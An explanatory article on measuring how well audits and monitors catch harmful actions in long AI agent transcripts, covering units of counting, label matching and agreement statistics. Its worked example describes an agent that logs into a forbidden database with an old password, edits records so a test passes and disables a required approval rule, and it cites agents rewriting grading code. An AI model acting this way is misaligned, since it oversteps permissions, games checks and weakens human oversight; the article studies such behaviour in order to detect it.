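# Recall and precision of audits of long AI agent transcripts

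## What do recall and precision mean for an audit of agent transcripts?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. A language model chooses each step, a program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or cost. A transcript is the record of one run. It contains the instructions, everything the model wrote, every tool call and every tool result. A single transcript can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Transluce, which built the transcript analysis tool Docent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of thousands of actions and millions of tokens.

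An audit is a review of transcripts, by people, models or both, that returns findings of harmful actions, meaning actions that break the audit's safety rule. Precision is the share of those findings that are correct. Recall is the share of the harmful actions in the transcripts that the audit found. Both terms come from information retrieval, the study of searching large collections. Lawyers who search company files for evidence adopted the field's vocabulary before AI evaluators did, though not smoothly. In *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2013) complained of "widespread misunderstanding" and set out common definitions for lawyers and judges.

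*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest thing to a common vocabulary for describing agent transcripts and their audits. It is a guide by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, with co-authors from other evaluators and universities. The guide defines a log as any record that an AI system generates, including timestamps and error codes, and a transcript as the sequence of inputs and outputs inside the log. A scanner is any automated method for detecting patterns in logs, even a simple phrase search. A monitor is a scanner built from a language model, which reads transcripts and flags or scores them. "Ground truth labels" is the guide's term for reference labels, the judgements that count as correct when someone scores the scanner.

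### A coding session and its audit

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a failing test in its billing software. The instructions let the agent change code in one repository but forbid it to touch the live customer database or the settings that control who must approve a change. The run takes 240 steps. At step 40, the agent deletes a whole folder. At step 131, after several failed repairs, it logs in to the live database with a password from an old configuration file and edits twelve customer records so that the test will pass. At step 212, it switches off the rule that a second programmer must approve each change. It ends by reporting, correctly, that all tests pass.

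Someone who checked only the result would record a success. Kirgis and colleagues argue against this kind of scoring because a correct final output can come from unsafe steps, and two failures can get the same score even if one agent made a syntax error and the other deleted a branch of the codebase.

The audit starts with a monitor, which checks the transcript against a written description of what to look for and flags steps 40 and 131. A flag means only that something there may be harmful, so a person reads the transcript at each one. The reviewer dismisses the flag at step 40 because the folder held temporary files that the agent had created a few minutes earlier. The login at step 131 broke an explicit instruction, so the reviewer confirms that flag and writes up a finding that gives its place in the transcript. Nobody reviews step 212 because the monitor didn't flag it.

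Much of the practical advice on building monitors is about how to pass their findings to a human reviewer. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the scanner cite the relevant passage, because scanners sometimes report things that plainly aren't in the transcript, and a citation lets the reviewer see this quickly. They also suggest reading a few turns before and after the passage. That might not be enough for step 40 if the agent created the folder thirty steps earlier.

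This audit takes place after the run has ended. A scanner working in real time might have blocked the login before any record changed, but it would have had to decide from the first 130 steps alone, and every false alarm would have halted legitimate work. A reviewer who comes afterwards has the whole transcript, though by then the twelve records have already changed. Having the whole transcript can matter a good deal. The guide's refusal scanner, for example, reads entire transcripts rather than stopping at the first refusal, because a model may refuse at first and comply later.

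Audits take place after the event, and they can be very large. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) describes OpenAI searching roughly 50 petabytes of data to establish what its agents had done without authorisation, a review that the company expected to take months. No team of people can read that much, so most of a collection that size is read by a machine or not at all, and the reviewers see what the machine passes on.

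### Four outcomes and four ratios

Each step in the billing session either was or wasn't harmful, and the monitor either did or didn't flag it. That gives four cases.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive (TP): step 131 | False positive (FP): step 40 |
| Not flagged | False negative (FN): step 212 | True negative (TN): the other 237 steps |

Four ratios follow from the counts:

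- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless units that the monitor flagged, and prevalence is the share of all units that are harmful. In the billing session, precision and recall are both 1/2, the false alarm rate is 1/238 (about 0.4%), and the prevalence is 2/240 (about 0.8%).

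One minus precision and the false alarm rate are easy to confuse, but they have different denominators. One minus precision is the share of flags that are wrong, which here is half. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless steps that are flagged, which here is one in 238. The first is more than a hundred times the second, so a vendor could make this monitor look good by quoting only the false alarm rate.

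Recall can be calculated here only because the session is invented and comes with a complete list of its harmful steps. In a real audit, step 212 would go unread. The reviewer would know that one of the two flags was confirmed, but not the number of false negatives (FN), so they couldn't calculate recall.

### Ten thousand transcripts

Suppose the monitor checks 10,000 transcripts, and we count whole transcripts instead of steps. A transcript is harmful if it contains at least one harmful action. (Counting the actions themselves raises other problems.) The monitor flags 200 transcripts. Human reviewers read all 200, confirm 120 as harmful and dismiss 80. We assume for now that the reviewers are always right.

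Precision is 120/200, or 0.60. This figure comes from reading all 200 flagged items, without any estimation, and anyone can check it by rereading them.

Recall is 120/(120 + FN), and FN is the number of harmful transcripts among the 9,800 that nobody has read. Nothing in the audit's results fixes that number. If it is zero, recall is 1. If all 9,800 were harmful, recall would be 0.012. Most people would find both extremes hard to believe, but the 200 readings don't rule either of them out, and the values in between are very different from one another:

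| Harmful transcripts among the 9,800 unread | Precision | Recall | Prevalence | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.2% | 0.81% |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.5% | 0.81% |
| 120 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2.4% | 0.82% |
| 480 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 6.0% | 0.85% |

A precision of 0.60 and a false alarm rate of 0.8% reveal almost nothing about how many harmful transcripts an audit missed. Both figures can be nearly the same whether the audit caught every harmful transcript or one in five. Telling these cases apart requires information about the transcripts the audit didn't flag, which an auditor can get by, for instance, reading a random sample of them. Dubois and colleagues tell evaluators to review non-detections whenever a scanner reports only its positive hits.

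Precision can rise while the audit gets worse. Suppose the monitor missed 30 harmful transcripts, so the collection holds 150. The team wants to avoid the 80 wasted readings, so it raises the monitor's threshold until only the 50 most blatant cases are flagged, all of which the reviewers confirm. Precision rises from 0.60 to 1.00, but recall falls from 0.80 to 0.33. The only visible sign of the drop in recall is a shorter list of findings, which a manager might take as good news about the agents. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall, but its precision equals the prevalence, here 1.5%, and reviewers still have to read every transcript.

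How much an audit should favour recall over precision depends on how much work a wrong flag creates. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such an event is rare, and a person can easily tell a real case from a mistaken one, so they advise the evaluator to concentrate on avoiding false negatives. That is surely right for 200 flags, because reading 80 harmless transcripts takes some days, and missing a deleted database could be far worse. The advice gets harder to follow as the collection grows. At the same flagging rate, reviewers would have 200,000 transcripts to read from a collection of ten million.

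Precision also depends directly on prevalence, so it is not a fixed property of a monitor. Consider the monitor in the second row, which has a recall of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.81%. If the same monitor runs on 10,000 transcripts from better-behaved agents, of which only 15 are harmful, it finds 12 of the harmful ones. It also flags about 81 harmless transcripts, because there are about as many harmless transcripts as before. Its precision therefore drops to 12/93, or 0.13.

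The precision of 0.60 describes the monitor's flags, with the reviewers' verdicts as reference labels. If the audit as a whole passes on only the 120 confirmed cases, its own precision is 1.00 by construction, and stays at 1.00 until a second judge checks the reviewers. The audit's recall is the product of the two stages' recalls. If the monitor flags 80% of harmful transcripts and reviewers correctly confirm 90% of the harmful ones they see, the audit has a recall of 0.72. The audit misses a harmful transcript whether the monitor fails to flag it or a reviewer dismisses it, but a dismissed transcript is also recorded as already reviewed.

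### What "open-ended" adds

The 9,800 unread transcripts would be a smaller problem if the audit had a narrow question to answer. In their guide, Dubois and colleagues work through an example of this kind, measuring how often agents refused to do security puzzles in which they had to find a hidden string. Their first scanner searched the transcripts for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". Reading by hand, they found clear refusals that used none of these. So they gave a language model four defined categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and checked it against 400 labelled samples. It reached an F1 score of 0.998 at distinguishing refusal from no refusal. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so both must have been close to 1.

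The researchers could compute recall because the question was closed. Every transcript in the sample had a right answer, which a researcher had written down, so the scanner's misses showed up as disagreements with those answers. Meridian Labs' *Validation*, the documentation for the software they used, similarly defines a validation set as a list of cases, each pairing a transcript with the result the scanner should return. Many existing checks also address closed questions. For example, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a judge in PaperBench, a test of AI research skill, that searches agent logs for blacklisted web addresses.

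In an open-ended audit, the auditor looks for any harm, including kinds that nobody thought of before the agent committed them, so there is no complete list of right answers to score the audit against. Such audits are needed. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases of agents that rewrote the code meant to grade them or refunded customers more than double the correct amount, and they argue that even rigorous evaluators can't foresee every shortcut.

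The same paper nevertheless advises evaluators to replace questions like "did the agent cheat?" with a rubric of necessary and sufficient conditions. Experiment designers also narrow the behaviour they test for. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses "audit" to mean a test in which an auditor model continues a real coding transcript and steers the agent towards a chosen behaviour. It keeps the scenarios narrow so that it is clearer whether the behaviour occurred. Narrowing the question makes the resulting number more trustworthy, but the number then applies only to the narrowed question, so a monitor could have a recall of 0.99 for unauthorised database logins and still miss step 212.

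Even the closed question in the guide was slightly open. While reviewing the validation results, the team noticed agents that quietly gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include these cases. The score of 0.998 came before that change. The guide also suggests giving a scanner an "other" category to surface unexpected patterns, but this helps only with patterns the scanner detects.

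Besides unread transcripts, a failure to specify what agents may do can also leave a gap in the list of right answers. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity academic at Monash University, says that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and that many organisations never specify what their agents may do. The billing company did, but if its instructions had lacked the line about approval settings, two careful reviewers could have read step 212 in full and still disagreed about whether the audit had missed anything.

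## What counts as one harmful action, and when has an audit found it?

By the count used so far, the agent in the billing session took two harmful actions, at steps 131 and 212. A reviewer could defend other totals. Step 131 included a database login and edits to twelve records, which might count as one harmful action, two (the login and the editing) or thirteen (the login and each edit). A reviewer who counts whole transcripts would count the session as one. The total is the denominator of recall, so an audit's recall depends on how the reviewer counts, even when the audit's findings stay the same.

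Suppose ten transcripts contain five harmful actions each, and an audit correctly reports one action in each of nine transcripts. Recall by transcript is 9/10, or 0.90. Recall by action is 9/50, or 0.18. A reader told only that recall was 0.90 will probably think the audit missed one harmful action in ten, when it missed 41 out of 50. If the nine findings had all come from two transcripts, recall by action would still be 0.18, but recall by transcript would fall to 0.20.

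Precision also depends on whether we count findings or transcripts. Suppose the audit also made one wrong finding in each of those nine transcripts. Half of its 18 findings would then be wrong, so its precision by finding would be 0.50, but its precision by transcript would be 1.00 because every transcript it flagged contains a harmful action.

### Transcripts, steps and episodes

Transcripts are easy to count because the logging software fixes where each one starts and stops. But an audit can correctly flag a transcript by accident. If the monitor had flagged only step 40, where the agent deleted its own temporary files, the billing transcript would still count as a hit because of what happened at steps 131 and 212.

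Steps also have clear boundaries, but the amount of work in a step varies. An agent can delete ten files with one shell command or with ten, and counting steps makes the same deletion look ten times worse in the second case.

Some harm arises only from several steps taken together. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,653 test tasks built around this problem. Each task pairs a harmful goal with a series of steps that look like ordinary work. Typically, the agent gets a workspace with a failing check and a file with missing fields, and it can pass the check only by filling in the fields so that the file does harm. One of the ten ways of disguising harm in these tasks, "recursive salami slicing", splits a harmful goal into routine subtasks.

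The researchers also gave the step descriptions, without any agent output, to four guard models (small models trained to label text as safe or unsafe). The guard models flagged between 0.9% and 4.1% of the tasks when they saw only the first step. When they saw all the steps, Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged 27% and three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17%. A monitor that judges each step in isolation would probably miss most harm of this kind. The experiment doesn't show how much it would miss, since real transcripts contain much more evidence than task descriptions, and current monitors are usually far larger models.

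In a related test on real transcripts, a judge model that knew the harmful goal read runs by an agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the OpenClaw framework. It judged 30% of the runs harmful after one round of interaction and 68% after three. Some of that rise must be new harm from the later rounds, and some may be early steps whose harm became clear only later. The figures don't separate the two. The share fell to 64% when the judge read whole runs. If one harmful action were enough to make a run harmful, reading further could never lower the share, so the judge was either judging each run as a whole or judging inconsistently.

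An episode is a connected series of steps that counts as one harmful action. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each operation is routine, but together they leak confidential data. Counting them as one episode matches how most people would describe what happened. But somebody has to decide where the episode begins, and two reviewers who agree that the agent leaked the file may disagree on whether the leak started with the search or with the move.

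### A verdict and a list of steps

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, define the auditor's task so that it covers both transcripts and steps. The auditor reads a completed transcript and returns two things:

- a label y, which is 1 if the transcript is unsafe and 0 if it is safe
- a set R = {(t₁, c₁), …, (tₘ, cₘ)}, in which each pair gives the number t of a risky step and its type c

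If y is 0, R must be empty. There are five types, each named after the constraint that the agent broke:

- goal: the user didn't authorise the action
- capability: the agent's tools or permissions didn't support it
- factual: the agent asserted something without evidence
- procedural: the agent skipped a required check or confirmation
- state: the agent lost track of what had happened, for example by reporting a failed email as sent

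A finer version splits these into twelve subtypes. The notation cannot represent episodes, so the three-step file leak would have to count as either one risky step or three.

The benchmark has 596 transcripts, averaging 24 steps each, with 978 risky steps in total. The researchers made most of the unsafe transcripts by rewriting one to three points in safe synthetic ones, with a model's help. In these transcripts, the agent goes wrong without anyone attacking it, for instance by submitting a bank transfer without confirming the recipient.

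The table shows how three language models did on the 536 synthetic transcripts: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (released in February 2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. A step counts as located if the model named a step within three steps of it. An answer is exactly right if the verdict, steps and types all match the reference labels. The last row shows calculated results for a hypothetical auditor that calls every transcript safe.

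| Auditor | Unsafe transcripts flagged | Risky steps located | Located with the right type (of five) | Whole answer exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 58.6% | 45.3% | 13.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 83.0% | 47.4% | 37.0% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.0% | 24.6% | 15.5% | 27.1% |
| "Safe" every time | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25.4% |

Sonnet flagged seven in eight unsafe transcripts but located fewer than three in five of the risky steps. Its flagging rate comes from a separate run with a different prompt, so the size of the gap is approximate. Trained human evaluators flagged 94.5% of the transcripts and located 89.3% of the steps, so most of the steps Sonnet missed could be located.

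The final column reverses the ranking. Qwen3-32B comes first although it found the least, and Sonnet does worse than an auditor that never reports anything. Exact agreement mostly rewards reporting nothing here, because 136 of the 536 transcripts are safe and an empty answer is exactly right for all of them. On an unsafe transcript, a single wrong step or type makes the whole answer count as wrong.

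Wang and colleagues also cut off each unsafe transcript just after its first risky action. Sonnet then flagged 40% of the shortened transcripts, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, flagged 45%. The models had evidently recognised many of the unsafe transcripts from what came later, perhaps a bad consequence or another risky action. A correct verdict on a transcript is therefore weak evidence that the auditor noticed any particular action in it.

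The scores that require the right type also need careful reading, because each risky step has only one correct type, even when two would be reasonable. An auditor might call step 212 of the billing session procedural, because the agent switched off a control without permission, while the labeller calls it a goal violation, because the agent broke an explicit instruction. The difference would hardly matter to an engineer reading the audit, but the auditor's answer would be scored as wrong. The labellers had an order of priority for such cases, which the prompts for the scored runs didn't give to the models. Wang and colleagues therefore describe these scores as conservative.

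### The first hazard step

Lin and colleagues needed exactly one harmful step per transcript. Their system is a guardrail, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and can stop it. To measure whether the guardrail acts in time, they label every unsafe transcript with its first hazard step, the earliest proposed action that would cause a concrete hazardous outcome if the agent carried it out. Three principles guide the labelling:

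1. The hazard must be concrete. An action that only looks sensitive or unsafe doesn't count.
2. The step must be the earliest one that crosses the safety boundary by itself, given the evidence in the transcript.
3. If the transcript doesn't show reliably where that boundary lies, it keeps its "unsafe" label but drops out of the timing scores.

In the file leak, the first hazard step is presumably the public link, since finding and moving the file exposed nothing. The rule also works for cumulative harm if there is a threshold. Suppose an agent may export up to 1,000 customer records and copies them out 100 at a time. It crosses the boundary at the eleventh batch, where a guardrail should stop it, though an incident report would need to cover all eleven. The third principle allows for uncertain cases, but it removes the hardest ones from the timing scores, so those scores may look better than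 they would on all unsafe transcripts.

These labels let the researchers separate catching an unsafe run from catching it early. On ASSE-Security, a collection of agent security cases, the guardrail intervened at some point in 77.2% of the unsafe transcripts, but before the first hazard step in only 34.8%. The 42-point difference includes both interventions at the hazard step itself, which still prevent the harm, and interventions that came too late.

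First-hazard labels are poorly suited to scoring an audit done after a run. In the billing session, only step 131 would be labeled, so an audit that found it but missed the disabled approval rule at step 212 would have a recall of 1.00. This isn't a problem for a guardrail, which would have halted the run at step 131, before the agent reached step 212.

### When a finding matches a label

Once the unit is settled, an evaluator still has to decide whether a finding and a reference label refer to the same thing. The strictest rule requires the same step number. This is often too strict, because it penalizes an audit for differences that also occur between careful human readers. On ASSE-Security, Lin and colleagues' two human reviewers chose the same first hazard step in 79.6% of cases, and steps no more than one apart in 89.6%.

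The usual remedy is a tolerance window, such as the three steps either side used in the HINTBench scores. In a short transcript, a window can be very easy to hit. If one of 24 steps is harmful, a single random guess lands within three steps of it about 27% of the time, and four well-spaced guesses are certain to include one that does. Those four guesses would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.25, so recall based on a window means little unless precision is given too. In a transcript of ten thousand steps, the same window is nearly as strict as an exact match. It seems better to base the window on how far a reviewer will read around a flag. If the reviewer reads ten steps either side, a flag eight steps away still leads them to the harmful action.

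Because windows can overlap, the scoring rule must say how many labels one finding can match. Wang and colleagues let each predicted step match only once. Without that limit, a single finding between two harmful steps would count as finding both. The order of pairing can also change recall. Suppose the harmful steps are 10 and 14 and the audit reports steps 8 and 12, with a window of three. If the scoring program pairs 12 with 10, then 8 has no partner, 14 counts as missed, and recall is 0.50. If it pairs 8 with 10 and 12 with 14, recall is 1.00. A scoring program should use the pairing that gives the most matches, not the first one it finds.

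Duplicate findings mainly affect precision. Suppose an audit makes four findings about the billing session: three describe the database login in different words, and one is wrong. If every true statement counts as correct, precision is 3/4. If only one finding may match the login and the other two count as errors, it is 1/4. Merging the duplicates before scoring gives 1/2. This last method seems the fairest, because a reviewer spends a little time reading a repeated finding, but much less than investigating a false one.

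### Matching written findings to expert ones

Many audits report their findings as prose, so you can't tell from step numbers whether they found a particular harmful action. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, where they had language models look for defects in agent benchmarks, such as an instruction that names the wrong file. Their matching method also applies to audits of agent transcripts, although they audited test tasks.

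The study defines one issue by what it takes to fix it, with two tests. Under the split test, two concerns are separate if someone could fix one while the other remained. Under the one-fix test, two findings are the same if one fix would remove both. In the main experiment, five models each audited 50 bioinformatics tasks, 17 of which experts had independently revised. Applying the split test to those 17 revisions gave 24 issues. A judge model then compared the findings with these issues, calling a match exact if the finding gave the same root cause and partial if it pointed to the right area without identifying the problem.

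| Auditor | Findings on all 50 tasks | Expert issues matched exactly | Matched exactly or partially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 | 13 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 102 | 12 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 114 | 11 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 9 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 8 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| All five together | 383 | 20 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

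Whether Opus or Flash is the better auditor depends on how much credit a partial match gets. Opus leads on exact matches, with a recall of 0.54 against 0.46. Flash leads if partial matches count in full, with 0.96 against 0.79. The two tie when a partial match counts as a third of an exact match, but the data don't establish what the right weight is. A partial match is much more useful to a reviewer who will investigate the area anyway than to someone who wants to apply the fix directly.

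Dividing 20 by 383 gives 5%, but this is not the pooled audit's precision. The 383 findings cover all 50 tasks, while the expert issues come from only 17. The pool also counts a defect up to five times if several models reported it. The researchers picked out 24 of the unmatched findings as strong candidates for real defects, and merging duplicates reduced these to five clusters. The expert list is also incomplete. In one task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples. All five models reported this but the experts did not, so those findings count as unmatched.

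The researchers checked by hand every exact match behind the figure of 20 out of 24 and found no mistakes. This is good protection against inflated recall, but not against a judge that is too strict, because the check didn't cover matches the judge had wrongly rejected.

### Weighting by severity

All of these scores treat a deleted database and a trivial breach as equals. A severity-weighted recall gives each harmful action i a weight wᵢ:

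weighted recall = (sum of wᵢ over the actions found) / (sum of wᵢ over all harmful actions)

Suppose a collection contains one database deletion and nine minor breaches. An audit that finds only the deletion has a plain recall of 0.10. If the deletion has a weight of 100 and each breach a weight of 1, the audit's weighted recall is 100/109, or 0.92. If the deletion has a weight of 10 instead, weighted recall is 10/19, or 0.53. Whoever picks the weights therefore has a good deal of control over the result.

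Severity scales exist for this kind of work. Tu and colleagues grade defects from low to critical, with critical meaning that the task is impossible or fundamentally broken, but their recall figures count every issue once, whatever its severity. Feng and colleagues use a judge model to score each run from 0 to 10, and they report the average. An average of 7 could mean that every run was fairly harmful or that 70% were as harmful as possible and the rest harmless, and an auditor would want to know which.

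Reporting recall separately for each level of severity avoids the arbitrary weights, but the top level may contain very few actions. If the collection contains only one deletion, recall for deletions can only be 0 or 1.

### Which unit suits which decision

Recall by transcript is a sensible measure for triage, where an audit is used to choose which transcripts a person should open. A reviewer who opens the billing transcript because of the login may well notice the disabled approval rule further down. This relies on the reviewer reading the whole transcript. When a transcript has hundreds of thousands of tokens, the reviewer will probably read only the passages around the flags. Recall by step, with a window as wide as the passage, is then closer to what the audit will achieve.

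To count incidents, an audit needs to group actions into episodes. The billing session has two, because a company reporting to its customers would describe the login and the twelve edits as one incident and the disabled approval rule as another. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers look at rates of constraint violation as well as outcomes before they release an agent. Developers can compare these rates between two agents only if they use the same rule for where one violation ends and the next begins.

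An engineer who wants to fix a cause needs far fewer findings. Suppose the 50 harmful actions in the ten transcripts have three causes, one of which is an old password left in a configuration file, and the nine correct findings include at least one example of each cause. The same audit then has a recall of 1.00 by cause, 0.90 by transcript and 0.18 by action. Recall by cause is the relevant figure for the engineer, because another forty examples of the same password would add little.

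But causes are harder to establish for agents than for benchmark tasks. Correcting a file name in a benchmark task's instructions removes that defect. If the company revokes the old password, however, the agent may look for another one, in which case the password was only part of the cause. Finding out requires running the agent again and comparing the number of harmful episodes before and after the repair. This comparison also depends on the audit's recall by episode, because findings could drop if the new episodes are harder for the audit to detect.

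## Which measures work when harmless actions cannot be counted?

Precision and recall need only the numbers of correct findings, false findings and missed actions. Several better-known measures also need the number of true negatives, the harmless units that the audit correctly did not flag. That number depends on the unit. The billing session had 237 true negatives when counted by step, but it contains 28,920 possible spans (runs of consecutive steps), of which 12,161 include neither harmful step. The wrong flag at step 40 wastes the same few minutes of the reviewer's time whichever unit is used, but it gives a false alarm rate of 1/238 (0.4%) by step and 1/12,161 (0.008%) by span. Counting tokens would give another rate.

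Dividing a transcript's length by the length of a typical harmful action does not give a reliable count of its harmless actions. Radiologists have the same problem with X-ray images, because nobody can count the places that could have held a lesion but didn't. Chakraborty's *Empirical plots*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring how well people read medical images, rejects the equivalent method of dividing the image's area by the lesion's. Lesions vary in size, they are more likely in some regions than in others, and readers don't give every region equal attention. All three objections apply to transcripts too. A harmful action can take one command or eighty steps, and pages of test output give an agent no chance to do harm.

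Suppose an audit makes 40 findings, 30 correct and 10 false, and misses 20 harmful actions. Its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.60. The table shows how other measures change as the assumed number of true negatives grows. Accuracy is the share of all units that the audit classified correctly. Specificity is the share of harmless units that it did not flag, or one minus the false alarm rate. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance.

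| True negatives | Accuracy | Specificity | Cohen's kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.667 |
| 1,000 | 0.972 | 0.990 | 0.652 | 0.667 |
| 10,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.667 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99997 | 0.99999 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The audit is the same in every row. Accuracy is the most misleading measure here because, in the third row, an audit that found nothing would score 0.995, while one that found 30 harmful actions would score 0.997.

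The area under the ROC curve has a similar weakness, because adding easy harmless units can raise it. An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the monitor's threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that a random harmful unit gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Suppose the area is 0.80 when the harmless units are 200 steps that look a little suspicious. If the evaluator adds 1,800 steps in which the agent only listed files, and all of them score below every harmful step, the area rises to (200 × 0.80 + 1,800 × 1) / 2,000, or 0.98, even though the monitor is no better at telling harmful steps from the 200 suspicious ones.

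Dubois and colleagues include accuracy and the area under the ROC curve among their recommended measures for transcript scanners. Both are reasonable for a scanner like their refusal scanner, which labels every transcript, because the true negatives are the transcripts that both scanner and researcher labelled as free of refusals. Finding an unknown number of actions inside a transcript is more like finding tumours in a scan, for which *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks-Based Automatic Breast Segmentation and Mass Detection in DCE-MRI* calls true negatives "meaningless".

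Sleep researchers get around this problem by classifying every sample when they look for spindles, brief bursts of brain activity, in overnight recordings. *Sleep spindle alterations in patients with Parkinson's disease* compares experts sample by sample, so each sample is a true positive, false positive, false negative or true negative, and the number of true negatives follows from the recording's length. An evaluator could do the same with tokens. But a harmful action that fills 3,000 tokens would then count a hundred times as much as one that fills 30, even though a short command can easily be more harmful than a long one.

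### Why kappa approaches F1

Kappa behaves differently from accuracy in the table. It rises at first and then settles at 0.667, which is the F1 score. Its definition is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of units on which two judges agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "harmful". The judges here are the audit and the reference labels. With 100 true negatives, Pₒ is 0.81 and Pₑ is 0.59, so kappa is 0.54.

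Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, showed that kappa approaches F1 as the number of negatives grows. They were interested in experts who mark phrases in a text, where there is no definite number of phrases that an expert could have marked. To see why the result holds, write kappa in terms of the four counts, with N for their total:

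κ = 2(TP·TN − FP·FN) / [(FP + FN)·N + 2(TP·TN − FP·FN)]

Divide the top and bottom by TN. As TN grows, the terms with FP·FN shrink to nothing and N/TN approaches 1, which leaves

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and that is F1. Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, derived the same limit for medical imaging. They also showed that kappa rises steadily towards it, so F1 is an upper bound on kappa.

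In their own data, the exact number of negatives matters little once it is large. Two radiologists independently read whole-body scans of 84 children and reported 249 distinct lesions, 173 of which both had found. As the number of true negatives increases, kappa approaches 0.820. It is 0.789 if each child is assumed to have 17 possible lesion sites, and 0.815 if each has 95. Only assuming no true negatives gives a meaningless result, a kappa of −0.129. Grouping the lesions by child had a larger effect than changing the number of sites from 17 to 95. When the researchers asked only whether each child had any lesion, kappa rose to 0.919, because radiologists who found different lesions in the same child now counted as agreeing.

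The limit lets an evaluator who wants a chance-corrected measure report F1 without making up a count of harmless actions. Two people who independently mark harmful actions in the same transcripts can also use F1 to report their agreement. GATE's *Appendix F*, part of a text-annotation toolkit's manual, likewise warns that kappa doesn't apply when annotators mark names in running text. The limit doesn't help when there are few possible findings. If an audit only checks whether an agent complied with each of six written rules, the evaluator can count the negatives and should use ordinary kappa.

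*Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical comparison of agreement statistics, objects that F1 ignores agreement on negatives and that its neutral value is about 0.5, while that of other statistics is 0. The second objection holds when about half the units are positive, but it matters little for long transcripts with few harmful units. An auditor that picked 40 units at random from 10,060, of which 50 were harmful, would find 0.2 harmful units on average, for an F1 of about 0.004.

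The Matthews correlation coefficient, another common alternative to F1, also uses true negatives. In the worked case it rises from 0.545 with 100 true negatives to 0.669 with 10,000, approaching the square root of precision times recall (0.671). The choice among the three measures hardly matters for a long transcript.

### F-beta and the Jaccard index

You can't tell from F1 whether an audit's main trouble is false findings or misses. Suppose a second audit, B, reviews the same transcripts as the first, A, and has the same F1:

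| | Audit A | Audit B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct findings | 30 | 45 |
| False findings | 10 | 40 |
| Missed actions | 20 | 5 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| F0.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F2 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Jaccard index | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Most people who worry about deleted databases would choose B, and F1 gives them no reason to. F-beta lets the evaluator say how much more one kind of error matters. With P for precision and R for recall,

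Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

or, in counts,

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP]

In the second form, a missed action weighs β² times as much as a false finding. F2 suits someone who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false finding, and F0.5 suits someone who thinks the reverse. With β = 10, audit A scores 0.601, which is very close to its recall, so someone with such a strong preference for avoiding misses may as well report recall and the number of false findings separately.

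F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, so it can also underrate an audit that does its job. *Biocuration with insufficient resources and fixed timelines*, which is about people who select scientific papers for databases, gives the example of a tool with 90% precision and 10% recall. Its F1 is 0.18, while a tool with 50% for both scores 0.50. The first may still be better for a team too small to read many papers. Two reviewers with a week to find some confirmed examples of an agent misbehaving are in a similar position. Because precision depends on prevalence, F1 does too, so F1 scores from collections with different shares of harmful actions aren't directly comparable.

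The Jaccard index leaves out the true negatives and doesn't double the weight of the hits:

J = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Weather forecasters call the Jaccard index the critical success index and use it for rare events such as tornadoes, because they cannot count the times a tornado did not occur. It is easier to explain than F1. It is the number of actions marked harmful in both the audit and the reference labels, divided by the number marked harmful in at least one of them. For a single set of counts, it adds no information to F1, since J = F1 / (2 − F1), and it always ranks audits in the same order. However, its values are lower, so comparing one team's Jaccard index with another team's F1 will make the first team look worse than it is.

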